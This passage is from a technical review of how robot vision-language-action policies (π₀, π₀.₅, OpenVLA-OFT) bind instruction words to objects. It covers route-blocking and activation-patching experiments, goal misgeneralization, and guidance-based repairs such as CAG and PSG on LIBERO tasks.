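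Zhang and colleagues used this method to find out why π₀.₅ seems to locate a moved object but still reaches for its old place. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of the name's attention that fell on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the object received 6.4 times as much attention from its own name as an average part of the image did, compared with 1.3 times when the instruction named something else in the scene. In π₀, the object received only 0.8 times the average from its own name. The two policies already differed in this way before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

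The arm's behaviour could mean that π₀.₅ never uses this location, or that something else outweighs it. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked each of the instruction's two routes to the arm, by stopping either image tokens or action tokens from attending to the instruction. They tested this in five LIBERO-Object scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another. The table shows how often the gripper first closed at each location, with 200 episodes per row.

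| Policy | Tokens that can't read the instruction | Moved object | Its old place | Other training place | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 |
| | Image tokens | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 |
| | Action tokens | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 |
| | Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 |
| π₀ | None | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| | Image tokens | 0 | 126 | 72 | 2 |
| | Action tokens | 0 | 198 | 0 | 2 |
| | Both | 2 | 128 | 69 | 1 |

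For π₀.₅, the results match the prediction for a policy that uses the link but is influenced more strongly by something else. Blocking the image route eliminated the correct reaches, and blocking the direct route more than doubled them. With both routes blocked, only 4 correct reaches remained, so the gain from blocking the direct route depended on the image route.

The count of 64 understates the effect. Zhang and colleagues excluded reaches in the two scenes where the moved object stood at the other training place, but kept those episodes in the total. Among the 120 episodes that could count, the rate rose from 24% to 53%. In the two excluded scenes, the agent closed on the requested object in 40 of 80 episodes, up from 14.

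With the direct route blocked, π₀.₅ still reached the requested object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes, because the object had not moved from its remembered location. Testing only these scenes would have suggested that the direct route hardly matters.

Zhang and colleagues also blocked only the requested object's name. Stopping image tokens from attending to it still reduced the reaches to zero, but stopping action tokens from attending to it left them at 30. The tokens for other words probably already contain information about the object by the time the action tokens attend to the instruction, so masking a word doesn't necessarily remove its influence. In MolmoAct2, Swann and colleagues found that four text tokens at one layer (the noun, a full stop, and two instances of "the") accounted for 89% of the effect of patching nearly all the text.

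Zhang and colleagues tested what the direct route carries by having action tokens read a different instruction from the one image tokens read. In the alphabet soup scene, the arm went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes when the action tokens read the original instruction, but in only 9 when they read a request for another object or no instruction. In the orange juice scene, the arm went to another object's old place in 16 of 50 episodes when the action tokens read that object's instruction, compared with none when they read the original.

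This is good evidence that the direct route can carry an instruction shortcut. But the two instructions that drew the arm were for objects with the same training place, so the experiment shows a pull toward only one of the suite's two places.

In π₀, neither block produced reaches that count as evidence of a link, which fits its weak name attention. Blocking the image route still affected its behaviour, sending the arm to the other training place in 72 episodes. The requested object happened to be there in 31 of them, but a policy choosing between two remembered places could produce these apparent successes without locating anything.

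### Blocking routes in familiar scenes

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked similar routes in π₀.₅ on ordinary LIBERO tasks. Its first block was broader because it stopped attention between image and text tokens in both directions. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes per suite.

| What they blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
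| Exchange between image and text tokens | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Action tokens reading the text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Both of these | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| Action tokens reading the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The results for Goal suggest that the route from vision to action in π₀.₅ also carries language. Success on Goal depends on the instruction, yet it stayed at 96.5% when action tokens couldn't read the text. When both language routes were blocked, it fell to about 10%, which a policy without language can achieve. The instruction was therefore reaching the arm through the image tokens. Shi and colleagues instead conclude that π₀.₅ depends mainly on the route from vision to action and that this limits the role of language.

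With both routes blocked, the success rates on Spatial, Goal and Long are also within 3 percentage points of the rates Fang and colleagues measured for π₀.₅ without an instruction, and the rate on Object is about 11 points lower. Blocking both routes seems to have much the same effect as deleting the instruction.

Results on the Long suite show why a failure after blocking doesn't necessarily mean the policy lost information it needed. Blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but also blocking the action tokens' access to text brought it back to 71.5%. The second block removed more information, so it can't have restored what the policy was missing. More likely, with only the first block in place, the action tokens received text tokens computed without image input. The network would never have processed such tokens in training, and they may have disrupted its movements.

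The 39.0% on Long came from blocking all the text tokens. In a separate check, blocking only the words of the instruction lowered π₀.₅'s success rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points. If that average covers the same four suites, most of the loss on Long must have come from the other text tokens, a start marker and a newline. These have no meaning of their own, but the network may use them to store information from elsewhere in the input.

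OpenVLA failed every task on all four suites when its action tokens couldn't attend to the text tokens, but this doesn't show that it needs the words for every task, because the mask also removes visual information. OpenVLA's image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so visual and language information first combine in the text tokens. The same mask can therefore test different things in two policies, and interpreting the result requires knowing which tokens can attend to which.

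### Injecting a whole episode

Grant and colleagues extended patching from a single moment to an entire episode. They recorded the activations at each step of one run and inserted them into another, a method they call activation injection.

In one experiment, π₀.₅ received one instruction while activations were injected from a run in the same scene with a different instruction. The injected activations determined its behaviour in 93.3% of cases. π₀.₅ was also given an empty instruction, with activations injected from a run with the correct instruction. Its movements then had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its normal ones, or 0.997 when only the first layer's activations were injected.

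They take these results as evidence that the visual pathway dominates. But the activations came from the backbone, PaliGemma, which processes the image and the instruction together, so injecting them gives the policy both. Injecting the whole first layer is almost the same as replacing the input, since every later layer works from the first layer's output. To isolate the visual contribution, they would have had to inject only the image tokens, as Swann and colleagues did.

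For injection across scenes, the donor and recipient had different tasks and surroundings. π₀.₅ completed the recipient's task in only 2.6% of 1,968 pairs. In 99.6% of pairs, its path was more like the donor's than the one it would normally take in the recipient's scene. The same was true of X-VLA's path in 99.8% of 3,150 pairs and OpenVLA-OFT's in 77.9% of 1,079.

The arm headed for the place where the donor's object had stood, even though the recipient's scene had something else there or nothing at all. Grant and colleagues infer that the activations specify movements to coordinates in the workspace. If they had encoded a command like "pick up the bowl", the policy should have searched for a bowl in the new scene.

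This argument depends on the policy seeing the new scene, but injection replaces all of a layer's activations, including those of the image tokens, so the policy was in effect looking at the donor's scene. A policy that finds objects perfectly would also go to the donor's coordinates, because the object appears to be there. The result is therefore consistent with both memorised movements and correct visual search.

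A better test is to inject only the word and leave the image tokens unchanged. Swann and colleagues' noun patch comes close to this. When the donor had the banana on the left and the recipient had it on the right, patching "banana" into the recipient sent the arm to the right. This means the early activations identified the object rather than its location, at least at the noun.

The cross-scene result for GR00T N1.5 is weaker than its overall rate suggests. The model's path was closer to the donor's in 57.0% of 270 pairs, and a random path would be closer about half the time. The separate rates for three LIBERO suites imply 90 pairs from each. The highest rate, 85.6%, was on Goal, but all the tasks in that suite share one scene, so those pairs aren't evidence about what happens across scenes. In the other two suites together, the path was closer to the donor's in only about 43% of pairs.

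### Measures that describe without intervening

Jiang and colleagues looked inside their policies without changing the activations during a run. In one analysis, they applied the network's final action readout to its intermediate layers, to see what movement each layer would produce if it were the last. For instruction $q$ at layer $l$ and denoising step $s$, they measured the difference from the prediction under the original instruction:

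$$D_q^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{d}\left\|\hat a_q^{(s,l)}-\hat a_{\text{orig}}^{(s,l)}\right\|^2.$$

Here $d$ is the number of action values in the comparison. Random sentences generally produced the largest differences, followed by requests for another visible object and then nouns for things outside the scene. The instruction therefore affected the predicted movement in all four policies, even when the arm still went to the usual target.

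This measure doesn't account for direction, so a movement toward the requested object gets the same score as an equally large movement away from it. The score $E$ is more useful here because it counts only movement toward the path for the other object.

Another analysis estimated how much of the input to π₀.₅'s action tokens came from each source. It weighted each token's value vector by attention and added up the contributions. Instruction tokens accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues describe the language contribution as weak.

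But π₀.₅'s image tokens already contain information from the instruction, so some of the contribution credited to the image also comes from language. The share doesn't predict the effect of blocking the instruction tokens either. When Zhang and colleagues blocked them in familiar LIBERO scenes, almost nothing changed, but when they did so after moving the object, correct reaches more than doubled. Masking the direct route barely changed how strongly the action tokens attended to the moved object, even though the arm reached it far more often.

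Jiang and colleagues also show an attention map in which the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the name stays on the tomato sauce. This single example is weak evidence about how π₀.₅ handles names in general, because BBQ sauce may be an unusual case. In all ten frames that Zhang and colleagues checked, some other object's name drew more attention to the BBQ sauce than its own name did. For alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name always drew the most.

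Jiang and colleagues also plotted the instruction activations in two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, the points clustered by named object, and afterwards the points from the middle layers clustered by scene. The factor analysis showed a similar shift. This may help explain why the policies developed a scene shortcut, but they say their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism. Even if most of the variation in a network's activations reflects the scene, the network can still use a small difference between words to choose an object.

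### When an altered network stops being informative

Patching or masking a network may put it in a state that no normal input would produce, so its behaviour may reflect damage instead of the missing information. This probably explains some of Grant and colleagues' results. OpenVLA-OFT completed every LIBERO-Object episode when the only change was an empty instruction. It completed only 14.6% after a further intervention on its activations, which the paper describes as injection in one place and as setting a layer to zero in another. Something other than the missing instruction must have caused the failures, because the policy had succeeded without it.

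They also set all the activations of X-VLA to zero, one layer at a time. Success fell to 0% for each of the 24 layers, and they conclude that every layer contributes essential information. That may be true, but erasing a whole layer would stop most networks from working, whatever the layer normally contributes.

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection better. They checked that each mask removed only the intended route, and that the network behaved exactly like the original when they blocked nothing. Damage is also unlikely to explain why correct reaches doubled when they blocked the direct route. If the block had just made the arm erratic, more episodes should have ended away from all the relevant places, but that number fell slightly, from 38 to 34.

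Their evidence from blocking the image route is somewhat weaker, because the block also raised those stray closes from 38 to 55 and reduced correct reaches in the original scenes to 213 of 250. Four of the five scenes were almost unaffected, so in the fifth the arm reached the object in at most half the episodes. The narrower block on the object's name greatly reduces this concern, since it also eliminated the correct reaches after the move but with only 42 stray closes.

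Patches have the advantage that every activation comes from a real run, but the combination can still be unnatural, for instance when image tokens from one scene are combined with text tokens from another. It helps to patch between runs that differ in only one respect and to include a control donor that should have no effect. The first donor in the cup example is such a control for location. When Swann and colleagues used it to patch the connections to the part of the network that generates movements, no patch shifted the path by more than about 2% of the way.

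These methods come from research on language models, where an investigator can often judge a patch by its effect on the next word. A robot receives a new image after every movement, so it may correct the effect of an early change or drift further off course. Swann and colleagues patched only the first step and compared predicted paths, so their results can't show how a change would affect a full task.

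They did test one conclusion in complete tasks. In each policy, patching one to three neighbouring connections between the backbone and the movement generator produced most of the effect. They then trained a version of π₀.₅ that connected the two at only three of its 18 layers. It succeeded in 67 of 100 real-robot trials, compared with 64 for the full version. In simulation, they adapted MolmoBot to use a single connection. It averaged 44.5% with the connection identified by patching and 17.8% with one from outside that region.

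These results support the choice of layers, but training may also have taught the policies to rely more on the connections that remained. The tasks in simulation and on the real robot did not test whether the same layers link the word to the object once the arm starts moving.

A close numerical fit to a network's activations can also mislead. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. When they first averaged the activations over tokens, the features accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but running π₀.₅ on the reconstructed activations reduced its success rate from 96% to 8%. Treating each token separately kept it at 94%. Averaging had discarded differences between tokens that the policy needed for its movements. In X-VLA, however, averaging worked better than treating tokens separately.

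Some researchers are developing measures specifically for robots. *Embodied Interpretability* reports that an attribution score based on interventions explained robot policies more faithfully than existing methods across several manipulation tasks. Researchers still need to check any such score against what the robot arm does.

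## Reaching a verdict and checking it against a repair

No single test separates all five explanations, but each explanation predicts its own combination of results. The table assumes counterbalanced scenes with familiar objects.

| Explanation | Instruction swap | Relocation test | Discrimination test | Binding probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not perceive the difference | No change, or a change that follows another feature or a place | The arm follows another feature or goes to a remembered place | No response separates the objects | Chance | No route carries a correct choice |
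| The word does not register | No change | The arm goes to the usual target or its old place | Some response separates them | Chance | Patching in another word changes nothing |
| The word has the wrong link | The choice changes, but to the wrong object or place | The arm follows the wrong feature, or goes to the named object's old place | Some response separates them | Chance for the requested object | Patching in another word moves the arm, but to the wrong object or place |
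| The link is right, but something else governs action | No change, or a change to the wrong place | Mostly wrong, perhaps with some correct reaches | Some response separates them | Success | Weakening the rival influence produces correct choices |
| The movement fails | The arm heads for the named object | The arm heads for the object's new position | Some response separates them | Success | Redirecting the arm doesn't improve the grasp |

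Testers rarely have all five results, and some common combinations leave two explanations standing.

| Results so far | Still possible | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| After a swap, the choice follows shape | No colour vision, or a word tied to shape | Discrimination test |
| The choice never changes, though the agent can tell the objects apart | An unregistered word, or a correct link that a scene shortcut outweighs | Binding probe, then weakening the shortcut |
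| The arm goes to the named object's old place | A word tied only to a place, or a correct link that a memory outweighs | Blocking each route from the instruction to the arm |
| The binding probe succeeds, but the arm never goes to the requested object | An unused link, or an outweighed one | Weakening the rival influence |
| The policy rarely completes the request, and nobody recorded its choices | Any of the five | Recording which object the arm approaches first |

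The first table has no separate row for a link that a probe can read but the arm never uses. Such a link has the same effect on behaviour as a word that doesn't register.

### Verdicts on three policies

OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀.₅ all fail when a tester moves the requested object in a LIBERO-Object scene, but their diagnoses differ. These diagnoses apply only to the versions fine-tuned on LIBERO and only to those scenes.

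OpenVLA-OFT uses a shortcut from the scene to a location, since its arm went to the same spot after every instruction swap and every object relocation. It follows instructions on LIBERO-Goal, but it is unclear whether the object's name has any link to the image in the Object scenes. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the name to a moved object and found it was 1.50 times the image average when the instruction named that object and 1.43 times when it named another. This small difference favours the explanation that the link is missing, rather than present but outweighed by the shortcut. Attention is weak evidence, however, and a binding probe is still needed in these scenes.

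The best verdict for π₀ is that it misbinds the object's name to a place. The name clearly affects the arm's movement, because swapping it sends the arm to where the newly named object was during training. Zhang and colleagues looked for a correct link between name and object inside the model by replacing only the object's name in the instruction and measuring how much each image token changed. The tokens on the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as tokens showing neither object in π₀.₅, but only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much in π₀.

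One result fits this verdict poorly. On CF-Spatial, π₀ touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials. Five of that suite's 15 requests repeat sentences from LIBERO-Spatial's training set, so π₀ might satisfy them by repeating a remembered movement. But even if it touched the right object in every trial of those five, its contact rate on the other ten, which ask for a ramekin or a cookie box, would still be about 56%. Some of that contact may be accidental, since π₀ sometimes touched two objects in one trial. We still need a test of whether π₀ can distinguish objects that shared a training place, such as the milk and the ketchup. Such a test would put both in new positions and ask for each in turn.

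π₀.₅ has a correct link for several objects, and a memory of where they used to stand outweighs it. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens raised completed tasks from 15 to 81 of 200, as well as the number of correct reaches. The verdict doesn't extend to every object. For BBQ sauce, the name doesn't pick out the right object in the image, so a missing or faulty link is more likely. It may not extend to every set of scenes either, since Jiang and colleagues found π₀.₅ going mostly to the usual target. The missing test is to exchange two objects, request the one that isn't the usual target, and block the direct route. If the arm still found the object, a habit of looking for the usual target couldn't be the reason.

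### How the description of the task changes the answer

Whether these are failures of goal or of capability depends partly on what the tester says the task was. An example is an arm that goes to the milk's old place after the milk has moved.

If the task is "pick up the milk", we need to know whether the policy could have done it. In 50 episodes, the moved milk was never the first object the released π₀.₅ closed its gripper on. With a run-time adjustment that didn't change its weights, it was the first in 46 episodes, and the policy completed the task in 41. This more than meets Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test, so by their definition the original failure was in the policy's goal rather than its capability.

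If the task is "find the named object", the capability being tested is linking the word to the image. π₀ shows almost no sign of being able to do this for moved objects, so its failure is a capability failure. For π₀.₅ the verdict depends on the object, and BBQ sauce would count as a capability failure but milk would not.

If the task is "go where the milk was", π₀'s behavior is not a failure. Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks, π₀ went to the requested object's old place in at least 466 of the 500 episodes where that object had been relocated. Because the milk was never relocated in the demonstrations, they fit this description of the task as well as they fit the other two.

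People choose between the descriptions based on what they wanted from the robot, and almost anyone who says "pick up the milk" wants the milk. This is enough to decide whether the robot failed, but not what kind of failure it was, because "pick up the milk" and "find the named object" both fairly describe the request.

### How the level of analysis changes the answer

The answer can also differ between a whole policy and its parts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent's actor, which chooses moves, had learned to move right, while its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a location. "The agent's goal" was therefore ambiguous,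 even though the network was trained on a single reward.

In π₀.₅, the backbone processes the image and the instruction, and an action module generates the movement. The backbone alone does reasonably well, because the object's name and the image tokens both respond to the object's new position. The error appears when the action module combines the backbone's output with information taken directly from the instruction. In π₀, the fault appears earlier, in the backbone. PaliGemma, the backbone that both policies started from, shifts its attention from a name to the moved object, but π₀ had lost that response before fine-tuning on LIBERO. A tester would give both policies the same label from behaviour alone, but would conclude from the backbones that π₀ has lost a capability that π₀.₅ has mostly kept.

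This division doesn't show that the action module alone is at fault. The direct route starts at the instruction tokens, which the backbone has already processed together with the image, so the memory of the old place may be stored partly in the backbone.

### Wrong goal, poor integration or no goal

The main reason to call an outweighed link a goal error is that the arm remains competent. It moves smoothly to a definite place and picks up what it finds there, and it handles the right object well once it reaches it. The run-time adjustment changed where the arm went but left its skill about the same. Among relocated LIBERO-Object episodes that began with a correct reach, the released π₀.₅ completed 75% before the adjustment and 78% after it.

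The other reading is that π₀.₅ has one aim, to fetch the milk, but estimates the milk's position badly. It has two sources of information, the current image and a memory tied to the word. These always agreed in training, so the network never learned which to rely on when they conflict. On this reading, π₀.₅ fails to integrate the two sources, which is closer to a capability failure.

The two readings predict different behaviour after the arm arrives at an empty spot. An arm whose goal is the old place has finished, whereas one whose goal is the object should carry on. Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl 22.5 cm and left its old place empty. π₀.₅ closed its gripper first on the bowl in only two of ten episodes but completed the task in five, so it recovered after closing somewhere else in at least three. That favours poor integration, though three episodes from one scene are weak evidence, and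 an arm that happened to drift near the bowl might also have recovered.

A third view is that these policies have no goal in the required sense. The formal definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies only if the pursuit of some reward explains the behaviour better than a plain rule for acting does. "On hearing 'milk', make this movement" is a short, plain rule. According to the paper, goal misgeneralization also requires training diverse enough to produce robust abilities, because agents otherwise tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. LIBERO-Object had little of this diversity, since it put its ten targets in only two places. The paper's distinction between goal and capability also relies on reinforcement learning, where the reward is separate from the workings of the environment. The paper describes goal and capability as hard to disentangle in supervised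 learning, the usual way to train robot policies from demonstrations.

A tester could check whether the arm is pursuing a goal by putting an obstacle in its usual path. If the arm found another way to the old place, it would be hard to describe it as replaying a movement. If it ran into the obstacle, mentioning a goal would add nothing to the description of the rule.

### What each explanation predicts about repairs

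The labels matter less to someone who has to fix the robot. Trying a fix also tests the diagnosis further, because the explanations predict different remedies.

| Explanation | Repair that should help | Repair that should not help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not perceive the difference | A sharper image or a better visual encoder | Amplifying the instruction |
| The word does not register | Training in scenes where the instruction determines the action | Amplifying the instruction, since it has no effect to amplify |
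| The word has the wrong link | Training that separates the confused features or places | Amplifying the instruction, which strengthens the wrong link |
| The link is right, but something else governs action | Strengthening the link or weakening its rival, with no new training | A sharper image |
| The movement fails | More practice at grasping | Any change that only redirects the arm |

### Amplifying the whole instruction

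Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from Fang and colleagues, runs the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{cond}}$ is the action predicted with the instruction and $a_{\text{uncond}}$ the one predicted without it. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the usual target is to the right and the requested object is to the left. The policy would move the arm 10 cm right without the instruction and 2 cm right with it. The instruction shifts the movement 8 cm to the left, but the arm still moves away from the requested object. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value Fang and colleagues chose for π₀ and π₀.₅, the movement is $10 + 1.5 \times (2 - 10) = -2$, or 2 cm to the left.

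The training-free version gets $a_{\text{uncond}}$ by giving the same policy an empty instruction. The other version gets it from a separate model trained without instructions. The table shows percentages, averaged over the four LIBERO-CF suites, for the ordinary policy, training-free CAG and CAG with the separate model.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Touched the usual target | Completed the usual task |
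|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 83.6 / 81.9 / 65.4 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π₀ | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 63.0 / 59.3 / 52.0 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 65.6 / 59.8 / 52.2 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |

π₀.₅ gained most, which fits the diagnosis of an outweighed link. For OpenVLA-OFT, the separate model nearly halved completion of the usual task, but completion of the request rose by less than two points. Guidance disrupted the habit without giving the arm a better destination, as one would expect if the word has little useful effect in these scenes. Some disruption is visible in π₀.₅ too. With training-free CAG, it completed the usual task 17.4 points less often and the request only 3.6 points more often, so many episodes ended with neither.

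On the real robot, CAG's benefit depended on what the policy had already learned. When training included no demonstrations of the four alternative tasks (left cup, right cup, plate and basket), CAG raised successes on them from 3 to 8 out of 40. All of that gain came from the plate, the only one of the four the policy could already do. With one demonstration of each alternative, CAG raised successes from 8 to 20, and with two, from 22 to 30. These results are consistent with Fang and colleagues' statement that guidance can't create a skill that is entirely absent.

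They also tried a standard recipe from image generation, which sometimes drops the instruction during training so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. With this version of π₀.₅, contact with the requested object on CF-Spatial fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, and contact with the usual target rose to 89.3%. Dropping instructions in training seems to be an effective way to produce a scene shortcut, so a tester could use it to create a positive control.

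### Amplifying one route and suppressing the other

CAG can backfire when the instruction has both a helpful and a harmful effect. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), by Zhang and colleagues, treats the two effects separately. At each of the small steps in which π₀.₅ builds a movement, PSG computes the correction $v$ as usual and then twice more, with one route blocked each time. The correction is $v_1$ when the main-camera image tokens can't attend to the noun phrases in the instruction, and $v_2$ when the action tokens can't attend to the instruction at all. The difference $v_g = v - v_1$ is the effect of linking names to the image, and the difference $v_d = v - v_2$ is the effect of the direct route. PSG then uses

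$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. It changes the arm's motion but leaves the opening and closing of the gripper alone.

For example, let positive numbers point toward the moved milk and negative ones toward its old place. If $v = -2$, $v_g = +1$ and $v_d = -4$, PSG gives $-2 + 5 + 4 = +7$. Suppose the two effects add, so that removing the whole instruction changes the correction by $-3$. CAG with $\omega = 1.5$ would then give $-2 + 0.5 \times (-3) = -3.5$, which sends the arm more strongly toward the milk's old place.

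Something like this happened when Zhang and colleagues moved the alphabet soup. CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. For orange juice, however, CAG raised correct reaches from 28% to 94%, so strengthening the whole instruction doesn't always strengthen the memory most. Over all ten relocated objects, CAG raised the reach rate from 22.0% to 26.6% and barely changed success. PSG raised the reach rate to 52.6% and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, PSG lost 1.5 points and CAG lost 9.0.

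Zhang and colleagues also tried each half of PSG alone, in 200 episodes per setting.

| Change to π₀.₅ | Correct first reaches | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 33 |
| Remove the name-to-image effect | 23 | 22 |
| Remove the direct effect | 75 | 58 |
| Amplify the name-to-image effect | 89 | 52 |
| Amplify the name-to-image effect and remove the direct effect | 105 | 84 |

These results closely match what an outweighed link would produce, since strengthening the link and weakening its rival each helped, and removing the link hurt. The main figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the weights $a$ and $b$ on tasks and starting states that overlap with the evaluation. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the selection, the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

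PSG's failures are at least as useful for the diagnosis. On π₀, it produced 6 correct reaches in 500 episodes and no completed tasks. On π₀.₅, it added 21 to 36 reaches in 50 episodes for soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, whose names attract attention to the right object. It added none for BBQ sauce, whose name does not attract attention to it. RSS, a fine-tuned version of π₀.₅, reached the moved BBQ sauce in 98% of episodes, so the arm could get there, and the released policy probably lacked a usable link between the name and the object.

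PSG also improved choices after an instruction swap in the LIBERO-Object scenes, though only from 13.0% to 23.0%. On LIBERO-CF, its average reach rate was 30.9%, almost the same as the 30.7% for CAG with a separate model. Those rates count first gripper closes on three of the four suites, so they aren't comparable with the contact rates of Fang and colleagues.

### Training that makes the instruction matter

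If the word doesn't register, there is nothing to amplify, and the fix has to come from training. One approach is to add counterfactual labels, which pair familiar observations with other instructions and the actions those instructions call for. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, and according to its title, such labels improve instruction following. In the information bound, the instruction's entropy given a scene is zero if that scene always came with the same instruction, and adding a second, equally common instruction raises it to one bit. A policy that ignores language can then no longer reach the lowest loss.

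A small share of varied data may be enough. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. But the variation has to be wide. In the maze experiment with the cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

New labels alone won't remove an instruction shortcut if each object stays in the same place, as in LIBERO-Goal. Xu and colleagues' policy, APT, may show the same pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, APT followed changed instructions more often than π₀.₅ did (50.1% against 44.6%) but reached moved objects less often (54.9% against 62.6%). The two policies have different backbones, so their training objectives may not explain these differences.

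LangForce, by Lian and colleagues, changes the training objective and keeps the data as they are. It is meant to reward actions from which one could work out the instruction better than from the image $v$ alone:

$$\log\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the instruction given the action and the image, and the denominator is its probability given only the image. Averaged over the training data, the ideal value of this log ratio is the mutual information $I(a;\ell\mid v)$, which can't exceed $H(\ell\mid v)$. If the image determines the instruction, the average is zero and there is nothing to reward. The objective can therefore only encourage a policy to use distinctions that are already in the data.

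The implemented version departs from this formula. It adds 64 learned tokens to the network and passes only their activations to the action module. During training, the tokens come either after the instruction, where they can attend to it, or before it, where they can attend only to the image. The extra reward depends on how much better the network predicts the instruction from the image and the image-only tokens than from the image alone. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from those tokens, because they contain only information already in the image. If the reward helps, it may do so indirectly, perhaps by preserving the backbone's ability to process language.

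LangForce raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% according to the paper's tables, although the text on its ablation gives 63.5%. The added tokens alone gave 57.5%. In a real scene with four vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 of 120. The results don't record which object the arm chose, so better handling could account for some of the gain. An instruction swap before and after training would show how much of the gain came from better use of the instruction.

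### Why a successful repair is not proof

A repair supports one diagnosis over another only to the extent that it was more likely to work under that diagnosis. For explanations $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{works})}{P(B\mid\text{works})} = \frac{P(\text{works}\mid A)}{P(\text{works}\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Counterfactual training should help both when the agent doesn't register a word and when it links the word to the wrong percept. The middle fraction is then close to one, so successful training doesn't help us tell which problem the agent had.

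Giving the agent the object's true position is even less informative about the cause of the failure. For LIBERO-Goal objects moved more than 30 cm, Zhang and colleagues replaced $v_g$ with a push toward that position. Correct reaches rose to 81%, from 50% with PSG and 24% with the released policy. The push would also have helped an agent that couldn't see the object or had never learned its name. The result does show that the arm can usually reach these places, but success was still only 18%, which points to a second fault in what the arm does after it arrives.

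PSG is better evidence because it uses only signals already in the network, and because its effect varied between objects and policies roughly as the diagnosis predicted. It still isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the two routes doesn't completely separate finding an object from remembering its place, so amplifying $v_g$ may amplify some of both. They also compared PSG's gains with attention for only five of the relocated objects.

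A repair is more informative if the tester predicts beforehand which objects it will help. The tester can also run a sham repair as a control, such as amplifying the effect of another object's name by the same amount. If the arm finds the milk as often when the tester amplifies "ketchup" as when they amplify "milk", the repair isn't working through the link between the word "milk" and the milk.
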